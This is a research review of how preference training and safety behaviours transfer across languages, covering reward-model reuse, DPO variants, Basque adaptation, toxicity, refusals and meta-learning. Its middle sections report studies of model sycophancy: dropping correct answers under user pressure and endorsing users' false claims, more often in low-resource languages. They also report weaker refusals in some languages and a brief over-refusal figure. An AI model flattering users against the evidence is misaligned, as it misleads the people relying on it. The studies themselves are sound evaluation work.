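Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of the other route in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that already covered 23 languages but had no preference training. They trained one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. For each mixture they tried DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several newly generated answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared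 the trained models' answers with the original model's on 200 translated prompts per language. The table shows average results, excluding ties, for languages not used in preference training.

| Method | Preference data | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| DPO | Five languages | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| RLOO | English only | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| RLOO | Five languages | 54.9% | 35.5% |

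Training on English preferences alone helped with RLOO, but the two-point margin for DPO is small enough to be chance. Adding four languages helped RLOO much more, without using any more prompts. Going from five languages to all 23 didn't improve results further on these open-ended questions, but it did help with summarisation. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the KL penalty, since β was 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, which left the RLOO models freer to change.

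The non-English data may also have taught the models to avoid text that sounds translated, which English pairs could not teach. Many of the non-English pairs compared an answer written directly in the language with one translated from English, and the reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Avoiding such text would help in languages outside the training set too.

### Why can a reward model do worse in its own language?

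Wu and colleagues compared reusing a reward model directly in another language with training a new one on translated ratings. Across all 30 pairs of summarisation languages, direct reuse had an average win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for translation. The gap is small, but translation also requires a separate reward model for each target language.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. Suppose a Spanish reward model accidentally gives high scores to certain Spanish words. A Spanish language model trained against it can raise its score by using those words more often. With an English reward model, the words that accidentally score high are English ones, which the Spanish model rarely writes. Wu and colleagues tested for this by predicting reward scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored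 another, a difference in the expected direction but too small to be conclusive.

Hong and colleagues propose a third explanation, that training on translated data damages the multilingual representations learned in pretraining. They fed the same passages to each reward model in five languages and measured how similar the representations were across languages. The English reward model stayed closest to the original model, while the Korean one represented the languages most alike. This pattern matches the accuracy results, but it is only a correlation, and poor translations could have caused both.

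Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, deliberately make languages more alike. Their method, DIAL, uses English preference pairs and unlabelled text in the target language. Part of the network, called the critic, learns to tell the two languages apart from their representations. The rest of the network learns to make this difficult while still predicting the English preferences. Its training minimises

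preference loss on English + W(English, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other.

The tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and preferences from three Reddit forums, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. On questions from the science forum, accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.63 in Korean, from 0.62 to 0.68 in Thai and from 0.59 to 0.62 in Chinese. Across all three forums, the average rose from 0.621 to 0.661, about the same as for a reward model trained on labelled pairs in the target language. Those labelled pairs were also translations of Reddit users' preferences, so the tests don't show whether DIAL would match a model trained on preferences collected from Korean, Thai or Chinese speakers.

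DIAL comes with a mathematical guarantee that makes its main assumption easy to see:

error in the target language ≤ error in English + (K/2) · W(English, target)

K limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between similar texts. Both error terms measure disagreement with the same "true" reward function, so the guarantee assumes that speakers of both languages want the same answers. If they don't, making the representations identical would only make the reward model apply English preferences more consistently.

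Making the representations of different languages more alike helped here, which is also puzzling because the most homogeneous reward models in the study by Hong and colleagues were among the less accurate. The results may be compatible, since Hong and colleagues measured the similarity of individual passages, while DIAL matches whole collections of text. But it is not clear how similar the representations should be.

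### Using English to choose answers in other languages

More recent methods have the model write several answers in the target language, then use something learned from English to decide which are good. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this without a reward model. For each question, the model writes 30 answers in English and 30 in each other language. The English answer most similar to the rest becomes the reference. In each other language, the answer closest to this reference becomes the preferred answer for DPO, and the furthest becomes the rejected one.

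The training used about 1,500 general instructions in each of five languages, and the tests covered those five and two others. Choosing the preferred and rejected answers by their similarity to English raised Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 59.5% to 81.5% in Bengali and from 52.3% to 62.4% in German. Choosing them at random also raised the win rate, to 65.2% in Bengali and 58.8% in German, possibly because the training includes a term that imitates the preferred answer. Choosing by similarity beat random choice by 16 points in Bengali but by under 4 points in German.

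Agreement with the most common English answer is reasonable evidence that an answer to a maths problem is right. But when the question is how to turn down a relative's request for money, the same rule counts any local way of answering as an error if it differs from the English one. CM-Align can therefore improve a model's general competence while making its advice more uniform across languages.

In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also used a reward model trained only on English preferences. They translated 20,000 instructions into six European languages, had each model write 64 answers to every prompt, and scored the answers with the reward model. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

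The method, CroCo, improved on both starting models in all seven languages tested when a Qwen model was the judge. Length-adjusted win rates were 53.8% to 58.4% for the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 55.5% to 66.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. EuroLLM also improved when trained separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. With Magistral, a model from another developer, as judge, the gains shrank, and the Aya model's win rate fell just below 50% in Danish and English. This may be because Magistral was less accurate on a multilingual test of judges, or because the reward model was also built on a Qwen model and the Qwen judge may have shared some of its preferences. There were no human judges to compare against.

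The same study tested whether translating the prompts improved results. On benchmarks of reading, knowledge and language skills, pairs in the target language improved EuroLLM by an average of 0.9 points across six languages, compared with 0.4 for English pairs. This advantage came from Italian, and across the other five languages English pairs did slightly better. Such benchmarks are a poor measure of how helpful a conversation is, but the results suggest that English pairs can be nearly as useful as pairs in the target language when the model already handles that language.

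The source of the answers mattered more. EuroLLM improved less when trained on the Aya model's answers than when trained on its own. The CroCo study found no benefit from generating new answers during training, whereas Dang and colleagues got their best transfer that way. However, CroCo's comparison covered only Danish and used a different training method.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, published in August 2026, address a weakness of pairs within one language. If both answers are in Swahili, the pair contains no information about whether the model should reply in Swahili or English. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), therefore ranks four answers to each target-language prompt:

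good target-language answer > good English answer > bad target-language answer > bad English answer

The loss adds up a DPO-style term for every pair in this ranking:

L = Σ Δᵢⱼ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), summed over all pairs where answer i ranks above answer j

Here, s is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], as in DPO, and the weight Δᵢⱼ makes some ranking mistakes count more than others. With one pair and a weight of 1, this loss is the same as DPO's. CRPO adds a term that trains the model to imitate the good target-language answer.

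For the experiments, a GPT-5 model translated 3,000 English preference pairs, a tenth of which were held back for testing. Because of the translation, this is no longer strictly zero-shot transfer, although the preferences still come from English data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for Llama 3 8B against a version with supervised fine-tuning only.

| Language | DPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|
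| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% |

Answers in Swahili and Bengali were worse after ordinary DPO than after fine-tuning alone, for all three models tested. CRPO did better than DPO in every case, but stayed below 50% in three of the six combinations of these languages and models. The judge penalised replies in the wrong language, so some of CRPO's advantage may come from replying in Swahili at all, rather than from giving better answers. CRPO's ranking is also debatable, because it puts a good English answer above a flawed Swahili one, even though the English answer is no use to someone who reads only Swahili.

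### When the model barely knows the language

For *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) had a native speaker grade answers to 100 prompts translated into Basque. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 91 correctly in English but only 6 in Basque, so its existing alignment had hardly carried over. DPO on about 61,000 translated pairs lowered the Basque score to 2. When they started from a version trained on Basque text and instructions, the same pairs raised the score from 23 to 30. With 100 prompts and one grader, neither change is certain, but the gap between the two starting models (6 and 23) is too large to be chance.

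In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to separate more systematically the effects of the starting model, the use of Basque text, and the language of the training instructions. Over two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote their own prompts and compared pairs of answers, giving 12,890 preferences. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to convert these preferences into a score for each version.

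Basque text made the largest difference. Adding 4.3 million Basque documents raised scores by more than 300 points when the model had no other Basque data. If the scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons.

Synthetic instructions added almost 100 points for models that started from Llama's instruction-tuned version. The researchers generated 4 million English instructions with Llama but used only about 1 million because that worked better, and they also translated instructions into Basque. With Basque text, the model scored 1,038 using English instructions alone and 1,050 using Basque instructions alone or both together, a difference within the margin of error. Learning to follow instructions in English therefore transferred well to Basque, but only when the model also had enough Basque text.

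Versions built on Llama's instruction-tuned model consistently beat those built on its base model, even when both received the same Basque text and instructions. This suggests that earlier alignment survives the move to a new language. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama's instruction-tuned model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and Sainz and colleagues did no preference training of their own.

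Basque text still helped at a larger scale. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama on it, along with English instructions, raised average benchmark accuracy from 68.1% to 77.5%. In the human comparisons, this model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the quality of its Basque, but trailed GPT-4o on content. This is among the few results here for a large model; CroCo and CRPO used models of at most 9 billion parameters. Weak knowledge of languages such as Basque may be less of a bottleneck for the leading models of late 2026.

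Alignment can also be added after the model has learned the language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, treat a model's weights as a long list of numbers and subtract the base model from its chat version:

chat vector = θ_chat − θ_base

They then add this difference to a version of the base model further pretrained in the new language. With Llama 2 13B and Traditional Chinese, this raised GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers to 80 translated questions from 6.13 out of 10, with Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning alone, to 7.37. The chat model given the same Chinese training scored only 6.46, perhaps because the Chinese text overwrote some of its alignment. The Basque study mixed instructions into the language training, which may be why an aligned starting model worked better there. A chat vector needs no preference data from the new language, but it contains everything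 that changed during chat training, including the original annotators' preferences.

### Better answers, or the answers local people prefer?

Most of these results come from translated prompts and automatic judges, which are reasonable for measuring general quality. Wu and colleagues checked their two judge models against human choices in English and Spanish and found that they agreed 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people usually agree with each other. But both languages are well-resourced, and an average agreement rate can hide questions on which local people consistently disagree with the judge.

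Translated prompts also leave out many of the questions where such disagreement is likely. Dang and colleagues used a test set whose creators had deliberately avoided references to particular cultures or places. Suppose an English-trained reward model picks the answer local speakers prefer 75% of the time on general questions, but only 45% of the time where local customs matter. If local customs matter in 2% of test prompts, its overall accuracy is 74%. If they matter in 30%, it is 66%, which still looks like successful transfer. Even with local prompts, researchers could therefore miss the problem unless they reported accuracy separately for questions where local customs matter.

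CM-Align used a better test set, which its creators adapted to each language and had people check, but a model still judged the answers. Wu and colleagues avoided that weakness by collecting human ratings of summaries, though what counts as a good summary probably varies less between cultures than what counts as good advice. They expected transfer to be weaker on culture-specific tasks but did not test this.

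The Basque comparisons come closest to measuring local preferences, because Basque speakers wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Their choices agreed well with the average of the Basque benchmarks, and particularly well with several benchmarks originally written in Basque. They did not correlate significantly with the average of the English benchmarks. Even the Basque benchmarks did not fully capture participants' preferences, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark reported for both models, yet participants ranked GPT-4o higher.

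Sainz and colleagues released these preferences, which allows a more direct test. Researchers could train one reward model on English preferences and another on part of the Basque data, then compare how well each predicts the choices of other Basque speakers. If the English model predicted choices as well on questions about local life as on requests for a summary or an email, that would be much stronger evidence that preferences transfer along with quality.

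## Do refusals, low toxicity and resistance to flattery carry over to other languages?

Safety training teaches a model to avoid toxic language, refuse harmful requests and disagree with users who are wrong. These behaviours could carry over to other languages less well than general answer quality, since a model with weak Khmer may misinterpret a harmful request and fail to refuse it. Training against toxicity in English transfers well to major languages. Refusal and resistance to flattery transfer less consistently, and small open models tend to do worst in languages where their general ability is poor. The leading models of 2026 look better, but their developers' published safety results cover few low-resource languages.

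### Toxicity

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text, with the non-toxic one preferred. They then tested the models in 17 languages on prompts likely to provoke toxic output. They sampled 25 short continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged across languages.

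| Model | Before English DPO | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The comparison is before and after English-only training, so the improvement in other languages is zero-shot transfer. The four larger models improved less, but Li and colleagues updated under 2% of those models' parameters, so size may not be the reason. After training, all six models' text was less fluent by an automatic measure.

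To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer in such a model adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

output(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the text so far, kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to, and f is a fixed function that turns the match between them into an activation aⱼ. The vector vⱼ determines which words the neuron makes more likely. Using a classifier trained on English comments, the researchers found that 36 of the 196,608 neurons promoted toxic words and were active on toxic English prompts. Several of these neurons each promoted related words in many languages. For example, one raised the probability of words for propaganda and corruption in English and Russian.

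These neurons also responded to toxic prompts in other languages, and English DPO reduced their activations in all 17. When the researchers lowered the 36 activations directly, without DPO, the average toxicity score fell from 0.175 to 0.032. So English pairs can reduce toxicity in Korean because the model partly relies on the same neurons for both languages. But the search started from English, so it would have missed any neurons that respond only to Korean abuse.

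If this account is right, transfer should be strongest where a model represents a sentence and its English translation similarly. To test this, Li and colleagues took 200 prompts in each language and measured how often mGPT's internal representations matched a prompt to its English version, a task called bilingual sentence retrieval. Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half the variation between languages. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

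Developers can therefore use retrieval as a screening test with only a few hundred translated sentences and no preference data. But all 17 languages were high- or mid-resource, because Perspective API does not cover lower-resource ones, so it is unknown whether the relationship holds for Yoruba or Lao. Li and colleagues also did not measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell, and English preference pairs may not contain the insults that matter most locally.

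### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence. Unlike toxicity, it can get worse with preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) measured sycophancy in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

They wrote prompts on 33 topics in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement, and used machine translation to produce versions in 37 other languages. Each prompt came with two fixed answers. For a user who says that eating only meat is best for everyone, one answer endorses the diet and the other points to the scientific consensus for a balanced one. The models wrote nothing themselves. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each model made each answer:

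S(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The answer y consists of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, which are the words or word fragments the model processes. Dividing by N stops longer answers from scoring lower just because of their length. The response counted as sycophantic if the agreeable answer had the higher score. Comparing scores avoids having to judge garbled text in languages the model writes badly.

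The study groups the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones and five that barely appear in instruction-tuning data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The table gives the sycophancy rate for each group.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Barely covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
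| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap was about as large on dangerous topics, such as illegal activity and substance use, as on neutral ones, so any caution the models had learned about dangerous topics did not narrow it. For Qwen, the rate rose between high-resource and barely covered languages by 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

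It is less clear that the models became more sycophantic. A model that understood neither answer would pick the agreeable one about half the time, and most of the rates for barely covered languages are not far from 50%, so much of the increase could come from poorer comprehension. Chance cannot explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the study's published examples, the agreeable answers tend to repeat more of the user's wording. Repeated words are easy to predict, so a model with a weak grasp of the language might favour those answers for that reason alone. The study also tested only finished models, so it cannot show how much preference training raised or lowered sycophancy in any language.

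Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost the same sycophancy rates in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Sarvam-M's developers optimised it for Indian languages, and most of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. A model therefore need not have a high sycophancy rate in a low-resource language if its developers have worked on that language.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. General-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages whose words split into more tokens. They call this evidence causal, which seems too strong for a correlation across languages that also differ in training data. They also measure splitting by counting the tokens between spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put a space after every word, so the count is inflated for three of the five languages with the least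 coverage.

### Major languages differ too

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) tested small commercial models from 2024 and found large differences in sycophancy even among major languages. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, told each model that a friend held the opinion, and asked whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts and classified the answers. The table shows how often each model agreed.

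| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |

Language had a statistically significant effect for all three models. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain all of it, because Gemini agreed with 43% of the opinions in French and 2% in Portuguese. Small differences in wording may have contributed. In the one example printed in every language, the Spanish translation leaves out the question about the model's stance.

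Agreement is also an imperfect measure of sycophancy. One opinion was that men and women should have equal rights, and a model may agree with that without flattering anyone. Counts of disagreement and neutral answers help to distinguish sycophancy from other changes. GPT-4o mini disagreed with 39 opinions in English and none in Arabic, which does look like sycophancy. Claude 3.5 Haiku both agreed and disagreed more often in Arabic, and its neutral answers fell from 328 to 184. Its neutrality had carried over poorly, which is a different problem from sycophancy. A better test would include opposite opinions on the same question and count how often a model agrees with both.

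*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, October 2026) avoids the difficulty with opinions by using multiple-choice questions that have a correct answer. The researchers asked 200 questions in each of six major languages, then challenged the model's answer in four ways, such as telling it that most people disagreed, without ever suggesting a particular alternative. They mainly measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

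Qwen 2.5 7B gave in to pressure most often in English, its best language. On questions about common misconceptions, it answered 70% correctly in English but abandoned 64% of those correct answers under pressure. In Japanese, it answered 60% correctly and abandoned only 10% of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave in often in every language. GPT-5.4 mini, the only 2026 model of the three, abandoned between 14% and 30% of its correct answers, depending on the language and the question set.

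The Qwen result is compatible with the 38-language study, which tested the same model, because all six of Pokharel and Agrawal's languages belong to that study's high-resource group. The result may have arisen because preference training taught Qwen to give way to users, mainly in English, and this habit transferred only partly to Japanese. In that case, incomplete transfer would have protected Japanese users from a flaw. Testing this would require asking Qwen the same questions before and after preference training, which Pokharel and Agrawal did not do.

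When models changed a wrong answer under pressure, the new answer was correct 40% to 45% of the time, so counting every change as sycophancy would make a model look worse in languages where it knows less. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced true sycophancy by 13 to 33 percentage points. Asking them to translate the question into English and reason in English reduced it by 16 to 34 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the reasoning rather than the language.

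Tone also varies by language in more recent Claude models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own analysis found the most warmth, including more affirmation, in Hindi and Arabic, and more questioning of assumptions in English and Russian. A warm response can still correct the user, so this is only weak evidence that sycophancy varies by language. Speakers of Hindi and Arabic might also prefer the warmer tone.

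### Refusals and safeguards

Refusal seems to carry over less reliably than low toxicity. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly, even to Chinese. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) found that the internal signal for refusal in one Qwen model was weak in Bashkir and Tajik but close to that in English in Belarusian.

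Developers can also screen requests with a separate classifier that decides whether each one is harmful before it reaches the main model. This protection doesn't depend on the main model's refusals, but the classifier also has to understand the language of the request. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only 1,000 English examples. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's reasoning about those examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

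For the final stage, the researchers translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. Where the classifier judged an example wrongly in one language but correctly in another, they paired the two outputs and marked the correct one as preferred. They then compared ordinary DPO with their own method, constrained alignment optimization (CAO), which adds a penalty:

L = L_DPO + KL( π(anchor) ‖ π_ref(anchor) )

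The anchor is the example that the classifier had judged correctly, together with its output. The penalty discourages changes to how the model handles that example while training repairs the failure in the other language. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a 100-point measure of accuracy that gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight. Each cell gives results on two benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat.

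| Language | Change with DPO | Change with CAO |
|---|---|---|
| English | +1.1, −1.1 | +1.5, −0.6 |
| French | −0.2, −1.5 | −1.2, −0.8 |
| Chinese | −5.3, −7.9 | −0.6, +0.9 |
| Japanese | −0.1, +2.1 | +1.1, +0.6 |
| Bengali | −0.1, −1.2 | +1.0, +0.6 |
| Hindi | −1.2, −1.2 | +1.3, +0.1 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the score in five of the six languages on each benchmark, although several of the drops are too small to mean much. The large drop in Chinese matters more because the classifier had handled Chinese well beforehand. Aligning languages with each other can evidently harm performance in a strong one, just as further training can erode safety more generally. CAO prevented most of the loss in Chinese but raised scores in Bengali and Hindi by at most 1.3 points. Afterwards, Bengali was still 7 points behind English on one benchmark and 11 on the other.

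The classifier trained on 1,000 examples did about as well in Bengali as GuardReasoner, a classifier of the same size trained on 127,600. It scored 72.1 and 73.6, compared with 70.5 and 73.9 for GuardReasoner. The two have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data size, but it suggests that collecting many more English examples would do little to improve performance in Bengali. The labels for both classifiers came from English data, so Bengali speakers had no say in what counted as harmful.

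### Does the gap persist in 2026 models?

Anthropic's models appear to refuse plainly harmful requests at similar rates across major languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers the same seven languages but reports only pooled results. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Rates could still differ between languages, especially without the system prompt. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the failures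 were in one language, its rate would be only 63% without the system prompt but above 96% on claude.ai. Over-refusal was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it, so the high scores did not come from refusing everything in unfamiliar languages.

Hindi is the only one of the seven that Shah and colleagues class as low-resource, and it has hundreds of millions of speakers. Anthropic tests academic knowledge more widely, in 42 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. One language scoring 34 points below the rest would lower that average by only 0.8 points, so the model could still be weak in some of them. But the result makes it unlikely that the model performs as badly in most of these languages as a 7-billion-parameter model does in Khmer. It is still unknown whether its refusals are equally reliable in Yoruba, but Anthropic could find out by running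 its existing safety tests in the 42 languages.

### The behaviour or the language?

When a model has had little training data in a language, its limited ability in that language seems to be the main obstacle to carryover. Toxicity fell least in the languages where mGPT had the least training data, and Sarvam-M did well in low-resource languages its developers had targeted but badly in those its training barely covered. Similarly, in the Basque results on general quality, English instructions helped only after the model had learned enough Basque.

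Among languages that a model knows well, the behaviour and how developers trained it matter more than the language. Qwen could answer questions in English but still abandoned its answers, so better English would not have fixed the problem. Low toxicity may be the easiest of the three behaviours to transfer because a model can reduce toxicity by making certain words less likely, whatever the conversation is about. Refusing appropriately requires understanding what the user wants, and resisting flattery requires knowing the right answer and sticking to it.

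This ranking is tentative because the studies used different models, languages and measures. To compare the three behaviours directly, researchers could train one model on English pairs for each behaviour separately, then measure the change in the same set of languages, including some the model handles poorly. If sentence retrieval predicted all three changes equally well, the model's ability in each language would be the better explanation. If it predicted only the fall in toxicity, developers would need to test refusal and sycophancy separately in every language they serve.

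## What can a few hundred preference pairs achieve in a new language?

A few hundred preference pairs can improve a small model's answers in a new language, provided the model has already trained on pairs from several other languages. The main evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who adapted models to eight languages with 100 pairs each. But ChatGPT supplied the preferences, so the results concern general answer quality more than what speakers of those languages want.

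Without that preparation, 100 pairs achieve little. After ordinary DPO on 100 pairs, the larger of the two models, BLOOM (open, 7.1 billion parameters), beat the original BLOOM in 52% of comparisons in French, 50% in Catalan and 57% in Romanian.

### Learning a good starting point

Lin and colleagues use Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a method that looks for a starting point from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. Each language counts as one task. A round of meta-training has three steps:

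1. Choose a few languages and draw some preference pairs from each.
2. For each language τ, copy the current parameters θ and train the copy briefly on that language's pairs. This inner step gives θ_τ = θ − α∇L_τ(θ), where L_τ is the preference loss in that language and α is the inner learning rate.
3. Measure each copy's loss on fresh pairs from the same language, and move the shared starting point in the direction that would reduce those losses. This outer step is θ ← θ − η · average of ∇L_τ(θ_τ), where η is the outer learning rate.

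The developer then discards the copies and begins the next round from the new θ. After 300 or 400 rounds, the developer takes the final θ and trains it in the ordinary way on the 100 pairs from the target language. In one version of the method, θ is the language model itself and L_τ is the DPO loss, while in the other, θ is the reward model used in RLHF.

Ordinary multilingual training, or joint training, skips the inner step and trains θ on pairs from all the languages together. It minimizes the average loss before adaptation, whereas meta-training minimizes the average loss after a little adaptation.

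### A toy case

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and two languages have these losses:

L_A(x) = 0.5x²  and  L_B(x) = 2(x − 1)²

The best value is 0 for language A and 1 for language B. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses, so it settles where x + 4(x − 1) = 0, at x = 0.8. This is closer to B's optimum than to A's because B's loss is steeper.

If the inner learning rate is 0.2, one step removes 20% of the distance to A's optimum and 80% of the distance to B's. Meta-training therefore minimises

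0.5(0.8x)² + 2(0.2(x − 1))²

which is lowest at x = 0.2. It starts near A because A learns slowly, while B can make up most of the distance in a single step.

| Training | Starting x | Total loss before the step | Distance from A's optimum after it | Distance from B's optimum after it | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Meta-training, exact | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
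| Meta-training, with shortcut | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The exact meta-trained starting point is about three times worse than the joint one before adaptation and about three times better after it. The last row shows a shortcut that Lin and colleagues take, like many users of MAML. Their outer step ignores how the inner step changes as the starting point moves, which would take a lot of computation to calculate for a large model. In the toy case, the shortcut's result falls between the other two.

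If both losses were equally steep, joint training and meta-training would both settle at 0.5. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a more general version of this for linear regression. Meta-training has a substantial advantage only if gradient descent learns some tasks more slowly than others, and the best solutions to the slow tasks lie close together and far from those to the fast ones. For languages, this would mean that the languages the model learns slowly all need similar changes to it. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

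The toy case also shows why a head start might not last. After 30 steps, a run from either starting point would be within 0.001 of the optimum it was approaching, and Lin and colleagues trained for 100 or 200 steps on their 100 pairs. But a real network has billions of parameters and many ways to fit 100 pairs, so the starting point probably influences which one it ends up with. The researchers also kept the version of BLOOM with the lowest loss on validation pairs, which can amount to stopping early and so preserve a head start. The validation pairs appear to be in addition to the 100, so a project with only 100 would need to set some aside.

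Lin and colleagues provide a mathematical guarantee too, for simplified models that are linear in a fixed set of features. It says that preparation in other languages saves at least this many adaptation steps compared with starting from a model fine-tuned only on the target language:

(1/(2ημ)) · ln( Rμ / 2σ² )

Here η is the learning rate during adaptation, μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, R is how far the fine-tuned model's preference loss is above the best possible, and σ² measures how much the languages differ. The benefit should therefore be largest when the fine-tuned model is poor and the languages are similar. Joint training also gets this benefit, and the extra gain from meta-training shrinks to zero as α does. However, the proof subtracts one upper limit on the number of steps from another, so it shows only that meta-training has the better guarantee, not that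 it always finishes sooner.

### Results with 100 pairs

The smaller model was a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Lin and colleagues prepared it with 12,000 preference pairs from each of four Romance languages, then adapted it to the target language. The table shows how often a reward model scored the adapted model's answers above the original model's on 1,000 prompts.

| Target language | DPO only | Joint training, then DPO | Meta-training, then DPO |
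|---|---|---|---|
| French | 53.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Catalan | 63.5% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| Romanian | 51.6% | 59.5% | 79.8% |
| Slovak | 64.0% | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Malayalam | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |

Meta-training did best in every language, although its lead over joint training in French and Catalan was small enough to be chance. In the other languages, it led by 8 to 21 points. That is more than the theory would suggest, since in the theory most of the benefit comes from using other languages at all.

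The study's most widely quoted figure, a gain of up to 33.4%, is a difference in percentage points. It comes from the reinforcement learning version of the small model in Indonesian, which had a win rate of 82.1% with meta-training and 48.7% without. In Slovak, the same comparison gave a gain of 1.1 points. The reinforcement learning version also needs example answers and extra prompts in the target language, so it uses more data than 100 preference pairs alone.

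BLOOM improved less. With 100 pairs, meta-training beat plain DPO by 5 to 8 points in French, Catalan and Romanian, and joint training by 1 to 5. The methods ranked the same in these three languages after adjusting for answer length, so length does not explain the ranking. Using GPT-4o to translate prompts into a high-resource language and the answers back did no better than meta-training.

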